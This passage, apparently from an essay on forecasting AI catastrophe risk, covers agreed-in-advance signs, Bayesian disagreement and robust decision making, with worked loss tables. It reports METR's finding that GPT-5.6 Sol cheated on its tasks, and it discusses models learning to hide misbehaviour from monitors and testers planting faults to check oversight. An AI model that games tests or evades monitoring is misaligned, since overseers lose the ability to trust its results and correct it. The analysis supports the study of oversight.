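METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, so the two higher figures go far beyond anything METR actually tested. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. To judge whether the model was dangerous, it relied more on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model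 was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

The analyst can do the same by splitting her range of 2% to 20% into two conditional forecasts, 2% if developers keep finding and repairing dangerous faults and 20% if oversight fails once AI systems pass a certain level of ability. The government can then see what the difference depends on.

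### Signs agreed in advance

Years without a catastrophe are little help in choosing between the analyst's models, so rival forecasters need an observation that is likely under one model and unlikely under the other. They can look for one together and agree beforehand in which direction each would revise their forecast if it happened.

Suppose one model puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 2%. An optimist gives the 20% model a weight of 20%, and a pessimist gives it 80%. Their probabilities of catastrophe are 5.6% and 16.4%, so they disagree about whether the risk is above 10%, the level at which the government would halt AI development. Testers regularly hide known faults in AI systems to see how many the human overseers find. The two forecasters agree to check whether the share of faults found falls by 2030 as the systems become more capable. Both think a fall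 has a 90% chance if the 20% model is right and a 10% chance if the 2% model is right. A fall would therefore multiply each forecaster's odds on the 20% model by nine, and no fall would divide them by nine.

| | Today | The share falls | The share does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's weight on the 20% model | 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Pessimist's weight on the 20% model | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| Optimist's probability of catastrophe | 5.6% | 14.5% | 2.5% |
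| Pessimist's probability of catastrophe | 16.4% | 19.5% | 7.5% |

Whatever the testers find, the gap between the two forecasters' probabilities shrinks from about 11 percentage points to 5. More importantly for the government, both probabilities end up on the same side of 10%.

Agreement about a sign does not always bring people closer in this way. The pessimist's odds on the 20% model remain 16 times the optimist's, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. The percentages converge only because both move towards the same end of the scale. If the two had started with weights of 1% and 20%, a fall in the share would have moved them further apart, to 8% and 69%, and they would have needed more signs to come together. Signs this strong are also hard to find. The best signs that sceptics and worried experts identified in 2023 would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap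 between the two groups.

Without an agreement, two people can interpret the same event in opposite ways, as in the earlier example of the model that finds security flaws. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. Many people would see it as good news if future models misbehaved much less, but METR said it could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

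Suppose two observers each give a 50% chance that OpenAI's next model is dangerous, and the model then misbehaves much less in tests than its predecessor. The first observer thought a safe model had a 60% chance of producing that result and a dangerous one had a 20% chance, so her credence that the model is dangerous falls to 25%. The second observer thinks dangerous models are good at hiding misbehavior. He thought a safe model had a 30% chance of producing that result and a dangerous one had a 60% chance, so his credence rises to 67%. Both followed Bayes' rule, and evidence they both accept led them to disagree.

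They could instead agree to test the company's monitors by having testers plant misbehaviour and see how much of it the monitors catch. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems. If the company gave them that access and the monitors caught nearly all the planted misbehaviour, the second observer would have less reason to think that a well-behaved model was hiding something.

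Forecasters also need to agree on whose data they will use. METR's report on Anthropic moved many of them towards earlier dates. In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that the length of real research tasks that AI can complete had grown far more slowly than influential forecasts implied. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different companies and measures. But because nobody had agreed beforehand which company and measure would count, forecasters can cite whichever finding suits them.

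### Policies that work in several futures

The government may have to act before any warning sign appears. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called *robust decision making* for choices like this, and have used it for long-term water planning, among other things. They start with the policies and look for the futures in which each one fails, whereas analysts usually estimate how likely each future is and then find the best policy.

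Researchers list the policies, the uncertain assumptions and the results that people care about, and build a model that connects them. Then a computer runs every policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. For each policy, the researchers look for what the bad results have in common, such as a long drought together with fast population growth. They use what they find to improve the policy and run it again. They wait until the end to ask whether the conditions for the remaining failures are likely enough to justify paying for more protection.

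A small version for the analyst's question needs only three futures. As before, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, while a halt causes a loss of 5 and certainly prevents the catastrophe. The government could also run tests, at a loss of 1, and halt only if they show that oversight is failing. The table gives the expected loss.

| | Risk is 2% | Risk is 20%, tests give warning in time | Risk is 20%, tests give no warning in time |
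|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test, and halt if oversight is failing | 3 | 6 | 21 |

Suppose the government says that a policy fails if it loses over 2 units more than the best option in the same future. Doing nothing then fails whenever the risk is 20%, and halting now fails when the risk is 2%. Testing fails only when the risk is 20% and the warning comes too late. Researchers can study whether tests would give enough warning, so the government can start with that question instead of the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can agree on.

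It can also fix the plan, for example by making companies stop at each new level of ability until the testers have finished. If this adds 1 unit of loss and guarantees a warning in time, the expected losses become 4, 7 and 7. The new plan's expected loss is then within 2 units of the best plan's in all three futures, though it is never the lowest.

The method still requires judgement. If the government were willing to lose 3 units more than the best option, halting now would never fail either. Someone also has to choose which futures to include. Testing fails in only one of the three futures, but nobody has said the futures are equally likely.

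The AI Futures Project has built part of what such an analysis would need. In August it added the leading company's training run to its model, which lets it estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available for AI development. Someone could run the model twice for each policy, with the disputed number set so that an automated coder arrives in 2028 in one run and 2049 in the other. If a policy worked in both cases, policymakers could choose it without waiting for the forecasters to settle their disagreement.

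In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi applies the same idea without a model. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes it will and has no fallback in case it takes longer.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they call for governments to respond more quickly to new evidence. Both recommendations also resemble robust decision making. The reader who also wanted the policies to help if the risk is high added a condition that is often harder to meet.

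In the example, if the risk were negligible, testing would cost 1 unit and prevent nothing. It would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition only if it had other benefits worth more than 1 unit, such as finding security flaws. It might well have such benefits, but it would not meet the reader's condition, because it loses 21 units if the risk is 20% and the warning comes too late. Making companies stop at each level would protect people in that case, but it costs 2 units, so it would need larger side benefits to be worthwhile if the risk were negligible.

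Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect restrictions on AI to increase existential risk, would probably object to the stops anyway. The analysis can include their expectation as another uncertain assumption. Suppose the stops added 3 percentage points to a risk that is otherwise 2%. The repaired plan would then lose 7 units instead of 4, while doing nothing would lose only 2, so the plan would fail in that future. The decision to adopt it would depend on whether the stops make a catastrophe more likely, and both sides would have to produce evidence about that.
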